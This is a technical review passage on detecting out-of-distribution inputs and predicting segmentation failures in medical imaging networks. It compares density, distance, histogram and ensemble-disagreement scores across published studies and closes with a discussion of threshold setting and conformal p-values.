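Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation*, modelled whole head CT scans instead of network features. Their aim was to protect a network that outlines bleeding in the brain. A scan of 176 × 208 × 176 voxels has more than six million values, too many for their density model, so they first compressed it. One network, a VQ-GAN, divides the scan into a grid of 11 × 13 × 11 cells and describes each cell by one of 256 learned codes. The scan becomes a sequence of 1,573 codes, *k*₁ to *k*₁₅₇₃. A transformer then predicts each code from the ones before it, and the log-likelihood of the scan is

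$$\log p(k)=\sum_{i=1}^{1573}\log p(k_i\mid k_1,\dots,k_{i-1})$$

Graham and colleagues trained both networks on 687 head CT scans that all contained bleeding, so "in-distribution" (ID) meant similar to those scans, not healthy. The ID test set was 47 scans from a separate clinical dataset. The far-OOD inputs came from ten datasets of other organs or other imaging methods, such as colon CT and head MRI. The AUROC was 1.00 on all ten.

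For near-OOD inputs, they altered the 47 test scans:

| Change to the head CT scan | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Weak noise (two levels) | 0.49 |
| Strong noise | 0.98 |
| Left and right swapped | 0.55 |
| Front and back, or top and bottom, swapped | 1.00 |
| Top slices deleted | 0.96 |
| Middle slices deleted | 1.00 |
| Skull removed | 1.00 |
| Background no longer black | 1.00 |
| All intensities reduced to 10% or 1% | 1.00 |

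The likelihood alarm did no better than chance on weak noise and little better on left-right swaps, which change a roughly symmetrical head very little. Graham and colleagues also tested whether the segmentation networks' confidence could separate real bleeds from false detections in the altered scans. It did so fairly well under noise and swaps, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.87. When the intensities were reduced, the AUROC was at most 0.36, meaning that false detections usually got higher confidence than real bleeds. Confidence therefore worked best on several changes that the likelihood alarm missed, and the alarm could reject scans on which confidence was misleading.

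Scans with low likelihood also tended to have many false detections in their segmentations, and Graham and colleagues proposed rejecting scans with a log-likelihood below −7,000. The normal test scans averaged −5,803 with a standard deviation of 256, so this threshold is almost five standard deviations below their mean. Graham and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the test results, so it still needs testing on new scans. The comparison also counted only false detections, so it doesn't show whether the threshold would reject a scan in which the network misses a bleed.

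Nalisnick and colleagues found that image models can give foreign images higher likelihoods than ID images. Graham and colleagues report that their final model did not do this, and suggest that transformers may be less prone to it. Their comparison of compression networks points to another explanation. Every version in the table below used a transformer to compute the likelihood, and only the compression changed. "Levels" are the stages by which the compression network shrinks the scan, and a discriminator is an extra network that penalises unrealistic reconstructions.

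| Compression network | Head MRI | Hippocampus MRI | Skull removed | Intensities at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels, trained on voxel error | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Four levels, trained on voxel error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Four levels, voxel error and discriminator | 0.85 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Final version | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the first version, every scan in these four groups had a higher likelihood than every normal scan, so the alarm would have accepted head scans darkened until they were almost black. Using a transformer is therefore not enough to prevent the reversal. The three-level version also separated colon, liver and lung CT perfectly, so tests on those organs alone would not have revealed the problem.

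### Densities of single channels and spectral signatures

Erdil and colleagues avoided a density in many dimensions by fitting a separate one to each channel of the network. For channel *c* in layer *l*, let *f_lc*(*x*) be the activation averaged over the image. Their kernel density estimate compares this number with the same number for *N* training images:

$$\hat p_{lc}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(f_{lc}(x)-f_{lc}(x_i)\big)^2}{\sigma_{lc}^2}\right)$$

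The width σ_lc controls how far each training image's influence reaches. The final score is a weighted sum of these values over all channels and layers. The weights come from a logistic regression trained, without OOD images, to separate training images from adversarially altered copies.

They tested the method on T1-weighted brain scans from Caltech and from the Human Connectome Project (HCP), using each in turn as reference data. For comparison, they applied kernel density estimation to whole images, following Bishop's idea.

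| Reference data | OOD data | AUROC, whole images | AUROC, channels | Miss rate, channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Stanford, T1-weighted | 0.817 | 0.893 | 44% |
| Caltech | HCP, T1-weighted | 0.758 | 0.940 | 43% |
| Caltech | HCP, T2-weighted | 0.929 | 0.946 | 40% |
| HCP | Stanford, T1-weighted | 0.390 | 0.904 | 45% |
| HCP | Caltech, T1-weighted | 0.172 | 0.968 | 12% |
| HCP | HCP, T2-weighted | 0.621 | 0.956 | 19% |

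The channel densities had the higher AUROC in every row. With HCP as reference data, the density of whole images again tended to be higher for the Caltech and Stanford scans than for the reference scans. Even an AUROC of 0.946 came with a miss rate of 40% for T2-weighted scans, which look plainly different from the T1-weighted reference data. The miss rates don't correspond to whole numbers of the 21 test patients, so they were probably computed over individual slices. A score that combined all the slices of a scan might do better.

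A separate test on photographs suggests that most of the gain came from treating channels separately. With CIFAR-100 as reference data and TinyImageNet as OOD data, the miss rate was 24% for Gaussians fitted to whole layers, 14% for a Gaussian per channel and 8% for a kernel density per channel. On house numbers, the Gaussian per channel had a lower miss rate than the kernel density (12% against 17%).

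Karimi and Gholipour (2020), in *Improving Calibration and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, summarised a scan by how its channels vary together. They arranged the network's last feature map as a matrix *F*, with one row per position in the image and one column for each of 14 channels, and computed its singular values *s*. These measure how strongly the features vary along 14 independent combinations of channels, without recording where in the image they do so. The spectral signature and the OOD score are

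$$q=\frac{\log s}{\lVert\log s\rVert},\qquad \text{score}(x)=\min_j\lVert q(x)-q(x_j)\rVert$$

where *x_j* runs over the training images. The score is thus a distance to the nearest training example, with no fitted density. Karimi and Gholipour set the threshold by comparing each training image with all the others, and placed it 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of those distances. Leaving an image out of its own comparison avoids the trivial distance of zero.

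The AUROC was 1.00 in all three experiments, against 0.62 to 0.67 for uncertainty based on dropout. In the first, the OOD scans showed organs that the network had not been trained to segment. In the second, a network trained on the brains of newborns received scans of fetal brains. The third used three types of liver MRI, with about 20 scans of each. A network trained on two of the types had a mean Dice score of only about 0.40 on the third, SPIR, and the alarm flagged it.

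Karimi and Gholipour counted data as OOD if the network performed poorly on it. When they trained on SPIR and one other scan type, the network segmented the remaining type well, with a Dice score of 0.89, so they counted that type as in-distribution even though its source was absent from training. The alarm did not go off for most of these scans. In this example, the distance matched the network's performance better than the scan type did, but the comparison involves only a few dozen scans.

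### A broader set of shifts

Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, tested several alarms on 13 shifts, most modelled on changes that occur in clinics. One network outlined lung nodules in chest CT, and another outlined vestibular schwannomas, tumours near the ear, in brain MRI. The researchers set each alarm's threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution test scans.

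The best general method, G-ODIN, had a mean miss rate of 59%. It changes the network's final layer so that the network also estimates whether an input is familiar. Of the methods designed for segmentation or three-dimensional scans, Karimi and Gholipour's did best, at 31%. MOOD-1, a learned monitor trained to find artificial anomalies pasted into scans, averaged 38%. It missed 11% of CT scans with artificial noise, which resembles its training examples, but 73% of MRI scans with motion artefacts.

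Vasiliuk and colleagues then showed that a much simpler alarm, without a neural network, could do better. They counted the voxels in each brightness range and compared this histogram with those of the training scans. The distance to the nearest training histogram gave a mean miss rate of 0.25. The table shows miss rates for some of the shifts. The Dice score on ID scans was 0.50 for CT and 0.92 for MRI.

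| Shift | Dice score | G-ODIN | Spectral signature | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT: head instead of chest | 0.21 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| CT: abdomen instead of chest | 0.03 | 56% | 13% | 51% |
| CT: patients with Covid-19 | 0.00 | 54% | 75% | 54% |
| CT: other scanners and protocols | 0.18 | 92% | 89% | 88% |
| MRI: other scanners and protocols | 0.89 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MRI: healthy people | 0.85 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
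| MRI: patients with glioblastoma | 0.86 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| MRI: motion artefacts | 0.91 | 93% | 58% | 0% |

In the two scanner shifts, the alarms were a poor guide to how much segmentation quality fell. New CT scanners and protocols were associated with a fall in Dice score from 0.50 to 0.18, but the methods tested missed 73% to 92% of those scans. With new MRI scanners, the score fell only from 0.92 to 0.89, yet three of the methods in the table flagged every scan. A hospital using such an alarm would have rejected many good MRI segmentations and accepted most of the poor CT ones.

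The healthy brains contain no tumour, so the correct output is an empty segmentation. The Dice score of 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.36, is consistent with the network correctly marking nothing in about 85% of these scans and marking something in the rest. The benchmark still counts flagging any of the healthy scans as a success. Vasiliuk and colleagues suggest counting the rejection of a correct output as a mistake instead.

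### Why the studies disagree

The two studies' results for the spectral signature conflict less than their averages do. Karimi and Gholipour tested shifts to new organs, new age groups or different MRI types, and Vasiliuk and colleagues also found no misses on head CT or on the three MRI shifts in scanner and population. The high miss rates came mainly from chest CT with new scanners or a new disease, and from artificial changes. An average over 13 shifts therefore depends heavily on which shifts the experimenters choose.

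Brightness probably explains much of the difference between MRI and CT. CT values follow a fixed physical scale, but MRI has no standard one, so a new MRI scanner can change the brightness of the whole image. Plain histograms can detect such a change without any knowledge of anatomy or the segmentation network, so the perfect MRI results of González and colleagues and of Karimi and Gholipour are weak evidence that network features add anything to a simple brightness check.

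The results on chest CT are harder to reconcile. González and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.96 on other lung datasets, while the best AUROC in Vasiliuk and colleagues' 2023 study was 0.73 for new CT scanners and 0.88 for patients with Covid-19. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the choice of threshold can't explain the gap. It might come from a difference in method, since Vasiliuk and colleagues did not test a Gaussian fitted to the segmentation network's features. Their only Mahalanobis distance used brightness histograms.

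The lung datasets may also have been easier to tell apart. The mean distance between slices was 4.8 mm in the challenge data, 8.0 mm in Mosmed and 1.0 mm in Radiopedia. nnU-Net resamples scans to a common spacing, but this can't restore detail missing from thickly sliced scans, so the alarm may have been detecting differences in slice spacing. Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded scans with fewer than 64 slices from their set of new CT scanners, which would have removed many thickly sliced ones. Running González and colleagues' alarm on that set would show how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the data.

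A common measure of shift size would make such comparisons easier. *MID* (2026) compares a dataset of images and their segmentations with a reference dataset, here abdominal CT. Held-out scans from the same source scored 0.011, abdominal MRI 0.278, prostate MRI 0.932, and heart MRI 0.949. The measure applies to whole datasets, so it could describe how hard a benchmark is but could not flag a single scan.

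The studies also label scans from new sources differently. Graham and colleagues counted scans from a separate clinical dataset as in-distribution and asked whether corrupted copies looked different from them. González and colleagues counted scans from other datasets as OOD. An alarm that flagged every scan from a new hospital would do well in González and colleagues' lung study but would have a high false alarm rate on Graham and colleagues' head scans. For Karimi and Gholipour, whether the alarm should flag those scans would depend on whether the network could segment them.

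## Medical segmentation: predicting which cases fail

A score that detects scans from a new hospital may still predict poorly which of their segmentations need correcting. Some studies therefore test how well a score separates good segmentations from bad ones, judged against an expert's segmentation of each test scan. Mahalanobis distances computed from a network's features have had mixed results in these tests, while disagreement between several networks has predicted failure more consistently.

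### Risk-coverage curves

A hospital can use a failure score to decide which segmentations to accept and which to send for review. The risk of a case is usually one minus its Dice score. Coverage is the share of cases accepted, starting with those that the score rates as safest. A risk-coverage curve plots the mean risk of the accepted cases against coverage. For *n* cases, the area under it is

$$\text{AURC}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_{(i)}$$

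where *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the risk of the case that the score ranks *i*-th safest.

Suppose a network segments four scans with a Dice score of 0.9 and a fifth with 0.4. A perfect predictor of segmentation quality would rank the failed scan last. The table compares this ranking with one that places the failed scan third.

| Scans accepted | Mean risk, failed scan last | Mean risk, failed scan third |
|---|---|---|
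| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AURC (average) | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The excess area, which is the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking, is about 0.06 here. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the mean risk of all the cases, 0.20, so its expected excess area is 0.08.

Unlike AUROC, the AURC doesn't need a cut-off between good and bad segmentations. It also falls if the network improves, even if the ranking stays the same. The excess area removes most of this effect.

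*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that the AURC gives too much weight to failures that score as very safe. In the example, moving the failed scan from last place to fourth adds 0.025 to the area, while moving it from second place to first adds 0.10. The paper's alternative divides the total risk of the accepted cases by the number of all cases. Each step then adds the same amount, 0.02. If every case is simply right or wrong, and *a* is the share that is right, the new area is

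$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

where AUROC_f is the probability that a random failure scores as riskier than a random success. For a given network, this measure therefore ranks scores in the same order as AUROC_f.

AURC values from different papers can also be hard to compare because of the software used to compute them. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one implementation arbitrarily separated cases with equal scores, which added noise. Another let the risk drop to zero at the end of the curve, which favoured some methods.

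### Four liver networks

In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) defined OOD by poor performance, labelling a scan OOD if the network's Dice score on it was below 0.95, wherever the scan came from. They considered 0.80 good enough for clinical use but preferred 0.95 because segmentations that score that high are unlikely to need editing.

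They tested four networks that outline the liver. Two were Swin UNETRs, which combine a transformer with a U-Net design, and two were nnU-Nets:

- The first Swin UNETR learned from 337 public MRI scans, and its test set was 27 scans from MD Anderson Cancer Center.
- The second Swin UNETR and an nnU-Net learned from 371 MRI scans. Their test set was 352 scans of 71 liver cancer patients at Houston Methodist Hospital.
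- The other nnU-Net learned from 2,840 CT scans, and its test set was 248 CT scans, mostly from MD Anderson.

Only one Houston scan reached 0.95 with the second Swin UNETR, so Woodland and colleagues lowered the cut-off for that network to 0.80.

They compared two distances, both computed from features in the middle of the network: the Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training scans, and the Euclidean distance to the *k*-th nearest training scan, which assumes no particular shape for the data. They computed each distance on the raw features and on versions reduced by average pooling, principal components or UMAP, a nonlinear method designed to keep similar scans close together. The table gives AUROCs for separating poor scans from acceptable ones.

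| Network | Poor scans | Mahalanobis, raw | Mahalanobis, shortened | Neighbour, raw | Neighbour, shortened | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, MD Anderson, Swin UNETR | 14 of 27 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| MRI, Houston, Swin UNETR | 7 of 352 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| MRI, Houston, nnU-Net | 349 of 352 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| CT, nnU-Net | 22 of 248 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

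The raw Mahalanobis distance was nearly useless on most of the networks. For the first network, each scan had 98,304 features, and inverting their covariance took about 2.6 hours and 75.5 gigabytes of storage. The distances averaged about 1,200 on the training scans, 1.47 billion on acceptable test scans and 1.52 billion on poor ones. They probably jumped because 337 training scans are far too few to estimate this covariance. A threshold set on the training scans would therefore reject almost every new scan, however well the network segmented it.

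Keeping 256 principal components raised the AUROC for this network from 0.48 to 0.93. The neighbour distance reached 0.87 without this step and took about 0.02 seconds per scan. Its best setting for this network was *k* = 256, with 337 training scans. The 256th nearest scan is farther away than three-quarters of the training set, so the score measured distance from most of the training set more than distance from similar scans.

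The figures for shortened features are probably too high, because Woodland and colleagues report the setting with the best AUROC on the test scans. They tried eight numbers of principal components, and the best was 256 for one network, 32 for two and 8 for another. A developer would have to choose the number using other data, as they recommend. The first test set also has only 27 scans, so a few scans can change the ranking of the methods. Its 14 poor and 13 acceptable scans form 182 pairs, and the gap between AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96 comes from five or six of those pairs.

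The near-perfect results for the Houston nnU-Net depend on only three acceptable scans. Most of the 349 "poor" scans had reasonable segmentations, since the mean Dice score was 0.90. When Woodland and colleagues lowered the Dice cut-off to 0.80, the best AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.78 for the Mahalanobis distance and from 0.98 to 0.82 for the neighbour distance. When they instead labelled the worse half of each test set as poor, the best Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.57 and 0.62 for the two Houston networks and 0.63 for CT.

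For the Houston Swin UNETR, a Mahalanobis distance threshold that caught at least 90% of the seven poor scans also flagged 34% of the acceptable ones, or about 117 scans. The distance was of little use for ranking the rest, since its correlation with the Dice score was only −0.14. The correlation was stronger on the 27 MD Anderson MRI scans, at −0.74.

The CT results may be low partly because the CT network's segmentations varied little in quality. Their Dice scores averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the task was mostly to separate excellent segmentations from slightly less good ones.

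The softmax score, one minus the average of the network's highest class probability over all voxels, beat both distances on the MD Anderson MRI and CT scans but did worse on the Houston scans, where it was close to chance. Woodland and colleagues also trained a Swin UNETR with dropout and an ensemble of five Swin UNETRs for the 27 MRI scans. The variation between five dropout passes separated poor scans from acceptable ones perfectly, and disagreement in the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.96. They did not test either method on the other sets, so it is unclear whether either would have beaten softmax at Houston.

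Some of the highest distances came from scans of unusual anatomy. Six of the 27 scans were of the same patient, who was missing parts of the liver because of a large tumour. Both distances were noticeably high for all six, although the Dice scores varied widely.

Image quality had a similar effect in an earlier version of the study, *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2023). With two principal components, the AUROC on the 27 scans was 0.90. Of 23 further scans that physicians had flagged for poor quality, 18 fell more than one standard deviation from the training mean. This is limited evidence of an effect, because 61% of points from a two-dimensional Gaussian lie that far out. The 23 scans had no expert segmentations, so we can't tell whether the network failed on them.

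### Ensemble disagreement in a wider benchmark

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compares failure scores for U-Nets trained on each of six public datasets. The training sets ranged from 26 cases for the prostate to 939 for single slices of brain tumours. Five of the test sets contained a shift, but the networks did well on some shifted scans and failed on some in-distribution ones.

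Many failure scores start from the entropy of the class probabilities at each pixel, which then has to be turned into one score for the scan. The plain average has a known bias. Uncertainty is usually high along an object's border because experts disagree slightly about where to draw it, so a large object raises the average even if the segmentation is good. Zenk and colleagues tried several alternatives:

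- One leaves out a strip four pixels wide around the predicted border.
- Another averages within small patches and uses the least confident patch.
- A third trains a regression model to predict the Dice score from five simple features, such as the object's size, the number of separate pieces and the mean confidence at its border.

On brain tumours, these three lowered a single network's AURC from 0.201 for the plain average to 0.156, 0.164 and 0.123. But on the prostate, the regression model raised it from 0.273 to 0.388, possibly because there were so few training cases.

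The most consistent score compares the masks predicted by five networks trained from different random starts. It is the average Dice score over the ten pairs of masks, and a low average means that the networks disagree. On brain tumours, this score had an AURC of 0.105, compared with 0.166 for the average entropy of the same five networks, so using an ensemble explains only part of the improvement.

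The table gives AURC values multiplied by 100, where lower is better. The last column gives the rank of the Mahalanobis distance among six methods. The other three were disagreement between dropout passes, a learned monitor that predicts the Dice score from the image and mask, and a variational autoencoder that scores how normal a mask looks.

| Dataset | Shift in the test data | Mean entropy, one network | Mahalanobis | Ensemble disagreement | Mahalanobis rank |
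|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, single slices | Artificial corruptions | 15.1 | 13.3 | 7.6 | 5th |
| Brain tumour | More low-grade tumours | 20.1 | 15.3 | 10.5 | 4th |
| Heart | New scanner vendors | 14.8 | 15.0 | 11.8 | 5th |
| Prostate | New hospitals | 27.3 | 33.7 | 23.0 | 6th |
| Covid-19 lesions | New hospitals | 36.5 | 28.5 | 24.0 | 3rd |
| Kidney tumour | None | 16.1 | 15.1 | 8.4 | 5th |

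Ensemble disagreement ranked first on every dataset, and dropout disagreement was a close second. Some of the ensemble's advantage comes from its better segmentations, which also improve the AURC. But Zenk and colleagues found a similar ranking when they used correlations with the Dice score, and these correlations don't measure overall segmentation quality.

When Zenk and colleagues tested the same Mahalanobis distances on detecting shifted scans instead of failures, the distances ranked first on most of the datasets. This largely reconciles their results with those of González and colleagues, who evaluated the method mainly on detecting shifts. In the failure test, the Mahalanobis distance achieved its best rank on Covid-19 lesions, the task for which González and colleagues developed it. On kidney tumours, where the test data contained no shift, its rank correlation with segmentation quality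 had a magnitude of only 0.03, compared with 0.67 for the learned monitor. The learned monitor often ranked third but did worse on prostate and Covid-19 scans, where the shifts were large.

The ranking changed little when Zenk and colleagues repeated the comparison with a measure of the distance between the predicted and true borders instead of the Dice score. This makes it less likely that ensemble disagreement had an unfair advantage from using Dice scores to predict a Dice score.

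Disagreement is a useful sign of failure because networks trained from different starting points often make different mistakes on an unfamiliar image. Some of the shifted prostate scans were taken with a coil inside the rectum, which changes the image, and no training scans used one. The networks often produced unstable masks for these scans, so their disagreement exposed the failure. In one kidney scan, however, all the networks marked the same wrong region, so there was no disagreement to reveal the error, making it a silent failure.

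Newer results also support ensembles. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) used disagreement between five models to detect structures with a Dice score below 0.7 on external CT and MRI scans, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94. Reviewing the flagged cases can still take a lot of work. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) combined three software packages and discarded the most uncertain results, removing 35% of the segmentations when it measured uncertainty by entropy and about 26% when it used variance.

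In *TRACE-Seg3D*, Le, Le and Tran (2026) varied the imaging conditions instead of the network. They trained a brain tumour network to describe each MRI scan with two lists of numbers, one meant to represent the disease and the other the imaging conditions. They then replaced a scan's second list with those from training scans and measured how much the predicted tumour changed at each voxel. Unlike a density, this measures whether a difference in imaging affects the output. But a mask that stays the same can still be wrong, as with the kidney ensemble. The method also depends on how well the network separates the two kinds of information, and Le and colleagues do not assume the separation is complete.

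### Scores that use the predicted mask

A failure score based on the density of whole-image features is the same for a good mask and a bad mask of the same image. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing Mahalanobis distances from features that depend on the mask. These scores need only the image and the mask, so they also work for commercial software that doesn't give access to its network's activations.

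They fitted each Gaussian to scans from one reference site, using masks drawn by experts, so a large distance means a predicted mask is unlike a correct one. For both scores, they used Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage to stabilise the covariance.

The first score uses the mask's shape. Joham and colleagues started with 14 measurements, such as maximum diameter, flatness and closeness to a sphere. They removed those that hardly varied, had many extreme values or largely duplicated others, which left six for the prostate and eleven for the hippocampus.

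The second score uses DINOv3, a large network pretrained on images without labels:

1. Draw the mask on each slice of the scan as a semi-transparent orange area.
2. Run the slice through DINOv3, which gives a feature vector for each small patch.
3. Average the vectors of the patches that overlap the mask, giving more weight to those that it covers more fully.
4. Average over the slices, giving more weight to those with a larger mask area.
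5. Normalise the result to length 1 and compute its Mahalanobis distance.

Joham and colleagues tested both scores on the output of nnU-Net ensembles. The prostate ensemble was trained on 30 scans from one site and tested on 86 scans from five others. The hippocampus ensemble was trained on healthy people and tested on 320 hippocampi from two other sites, one with schizophrenia patients and healthy people and the other with elderly people and Alzheimer's patients. The table gives the excess area multiplied by 100. "Pooled" means that all test cases were ranked together, and "within sites" means that each site's cases were ranked separately and the results averaged over the sites.

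| Score | Prostate, pooled | Prostate, within sites | Hippocampus, pooled | Hippocampus, within sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, whole image | 6.6 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| DINOv3, whole image with mask drawn on | 6.3 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| DINOv3, patches under the mask | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| DINOv3, patches under the drawn-on mask | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Mask shape | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
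| Registration to reference scans | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Within prostate sites, the excess was 7.3 with whole-image features (95% interval 3.9 to 9.8) and 3.0 with features focused on the mask (95% interval 1.5 to 4.2). These figures are uncertain because the sites were small. Drawing the mask on the image did not help by itself, probably because the mask changes only a small part of what whole-image features describe. Two other pretrained networks, one adapted to radiology and one trained on three-dimensional scans, also did better with features focused on the mask.

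The last row is an older method that aligns the test scan with every reference scan, transfers the predicted mask to each and takes the best Dice score with an expert's mask. It had the lowest average excess within sites, but its differences from the two best Mahalanobis scores were within the margin of error. It also requires the reference scans, while the Mahalanobis scores require only a mean and a covariance. Ensemble disagreement had an excess of 3.7 within prostate sites and remained slightly better than both Mahalanobis scores on the hippocampus.

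Shape is probably less useful for lesions, which have no standard shape, as Joham and colleagues point out. Zenk and colleagues' benchmark partly supports this. Its autoencoder, which also learned what correct masks look like, came third on the prostate but last on brain tumours and Covid-19 lesions. It also came last on the heart, which has a fairly standard shape, so other weaknesses must have contributed. A shape score can also miss a mask that has a normal shape but is in the wrong place.

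### Recognising the hospital instead of the failure

Pooling scans from several hospitals can make a score look good at finding failures when it only distinguishes the hospitals. Suppose a network's Dice coefficients are 0.95 and 0.85 on two scans from hospital A, and 0.30 and 0.10 on two scans from hospital B. A score could rank both of A's scans as safer than B's, but within each hospital rank the scan with the lower Dice coefficient as safer.

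| Evaluation | Excess area × 100, this score | Expected for a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 4.2 | 22.5 |
| Within hospitals | 7.5 | 3.8 |

Within each hospital, the score ranks scans in exactly the reverse of the correct order, so staff at either one would do better to choose scans for review at random. The score looks far better than chance only when the two hospitals' scans are pooled.

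This effect could be large in the prostate data of Joham and colleagues, because the mean Dice score ranged from 0.18 at one site to 0.89 at another. Whole-image DINOv3 features had an excess of 6.6 when the sites were pooled, compared with 7.3 within sites. The gap was larger for a Euclidean distance between standard image measurements, which had an excess of 5.5 pooled and 7.5 within sites. Both scores partly tracked how hard each site was for the network, which is of little help in identifying the failed scans at a given site.

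Pooling also gives large sites more influence. One site supplied 270 of the 320 hippocampi, so a score could do badly at the other site with little effect on its pooled result.

The appropriate evaluation depends on who will use the score. A team that corrects segmentations from many hospitals benefits from knowing which hospitals have the most failures, and a pooled ranking measures this. A radiologist who sees scans from only one hospital needs a score that works within that hospital. Joham and colleagues recommend reporting both pooled and within-hospital results.

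The distinction also affects how to read the other two studies. Each of Woodland and colleagues' MRI test sets came from a single hospital, so recognising the hospital could not have raised those AUROCs. Zenk and colleagues pooled their test scans, which can improve a score's results if it recognises the source, yet the Mahalanobis distance came last on the prostate. This may be partly because scans from an unfamiliar hospital are not always harder to segment. In Joham and colleagues' study, three of the prostate sites used a coil inside the rectum and the reference site did not. The mean Dice scores at these three sites were 0.18, 0.63 and 0.89.

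## Setting the threshold and monitoring over time

Using a density score as an alarm requires a threshold. The usual method is to score ID inputs that were not used to train the network or fit the density, then set the threshold at a quantile of those scores. If the threshold is the 95th percentile and future ID inputs resemble the held-out ones, the alarm will flag about 5% of them, regardless of which score is used or how the features are distributed.

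### Formulas and training scores

The chi-square threshold needs no held-out data, but it assumes the features are Gaussian. With 512 Gaussian features, 95% of squared Mahalanobis distances are below 566, which is only about 10% above their mean of 512. A small departure from the Gaussian shape can therefore greatly increase the false alarm rate. Suppose half of the inputs have squared distances 1.2 times as large as the Gaussian predicts, and the other half 0.8 times as large. The fitted mean and covariance are still correct, but the alarm flags about 90% of the first half and almost none of the second, so the false alarm rate is 45% instead of 5%. Hjort's threshold, which holds for any distribution, would be 512/0.05 = 10,240. It avoids this problem, but it is 18 times as high and would probably miss most shifted inputs.

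Scores on the data used for fitting are too low. In the earlier example with 1,000 points and 500 features, new points had about twice the average squared distance of the fitted ones. For *n* Gaussian points with *d* features, the average for new points is

$$d\cdot\frac{n+1}{n-d-2}$$

With 1,000 points and 10 features, the gap is about 1%. With more features than points, the formula no longer applies and the gap can be enormous, as it was for Woodland and colleagues' liver scans. The network may also place its training inputs closer to their class means than it places new inputs, because it learned from them.

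Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, set their thresholds on training data. They monitored four networks that distinguish genuine from computer-generated speech, fitting one Gaussian to the genuine training recordings and one to the fakes. The monitor raised an alert if a recording was close to neither group or close to both. A recording counted as close to a group if its distance was within the 95th percentile of that group's training distances. On test recordings from the same benchmark as the training data, the monitor raised alerts for 18% to 81% of them. Some of these alerts reflected real shift, because the test set had different speakers and speech synthesisers.

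The alert rate was a poor indicator of the detectors' errors. One detector's error rate rose from 1.4% on its own benchmark to 17.5% on a newer one, but the share of recordings with alerts hardly changed, at 21.0% and 20.3%. Another detector accepted 59% of the fakes in a different benchmark as genuine. Fewer than 1% were accepted without an alert, but only because the monitor flagged 99.7% of all recordings in that benchmark. These tests replayed stored benchmark recordings, despite the paper's title.

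### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value compares a new input's score with the scores of *n* held-out ID inputs. If high scores mean unusual inputs, the formula is

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The numerator counts the held-out inputs that look at least as unusual as *x*, plus *x* itself. An alarm with a 5% false alarm rate flags *x* if *p*(*x*) is at most 0.05.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out inputs and the new one is equally likely, as it is when all of them are drawn independently from one population. The new input is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks, so it lands among the most unusual 5% at most 5% of the time. CT slices can break this condition. If 2,000 held-out slices come from 20 patients, they resemble one another more than they resemble a slice from a new patient, and the developer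 has closer to 20 cases than 2,000.

With *n* held-out cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so an alarm at the 5% level needs at least 19 cases. With only four, as in Gonzalez and colleagues' 2021 lung study, an alarm that goes off when a new score exceeds the highest held-out score has an average false alarm rate of 20%.

With 99 held-out cases, the 5% rule flags an input if its score is above the 95th smallest held-out score. The false alarm rate is 5% on average over many possible sets of 99 cases, but a developer has only one set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the distribution of the true rate, which in this case is a Beta distribution with parameters 5 and 95. Its mean is 5% and its standard deviation is

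$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{101}}\approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 percentage points. About one in forty developers who follow this procedure will get an alarm with a true false alarm rate above 10%. With 999 cases and the threshold at the 950th smallest score, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

Bates and colleagues also show how to raise the p-values so that they are valid for the developer's own held-out set with a chosen probability. With 1,000 held-out cases and a probability of 90%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The alarm then detects fewer shifted inputs.

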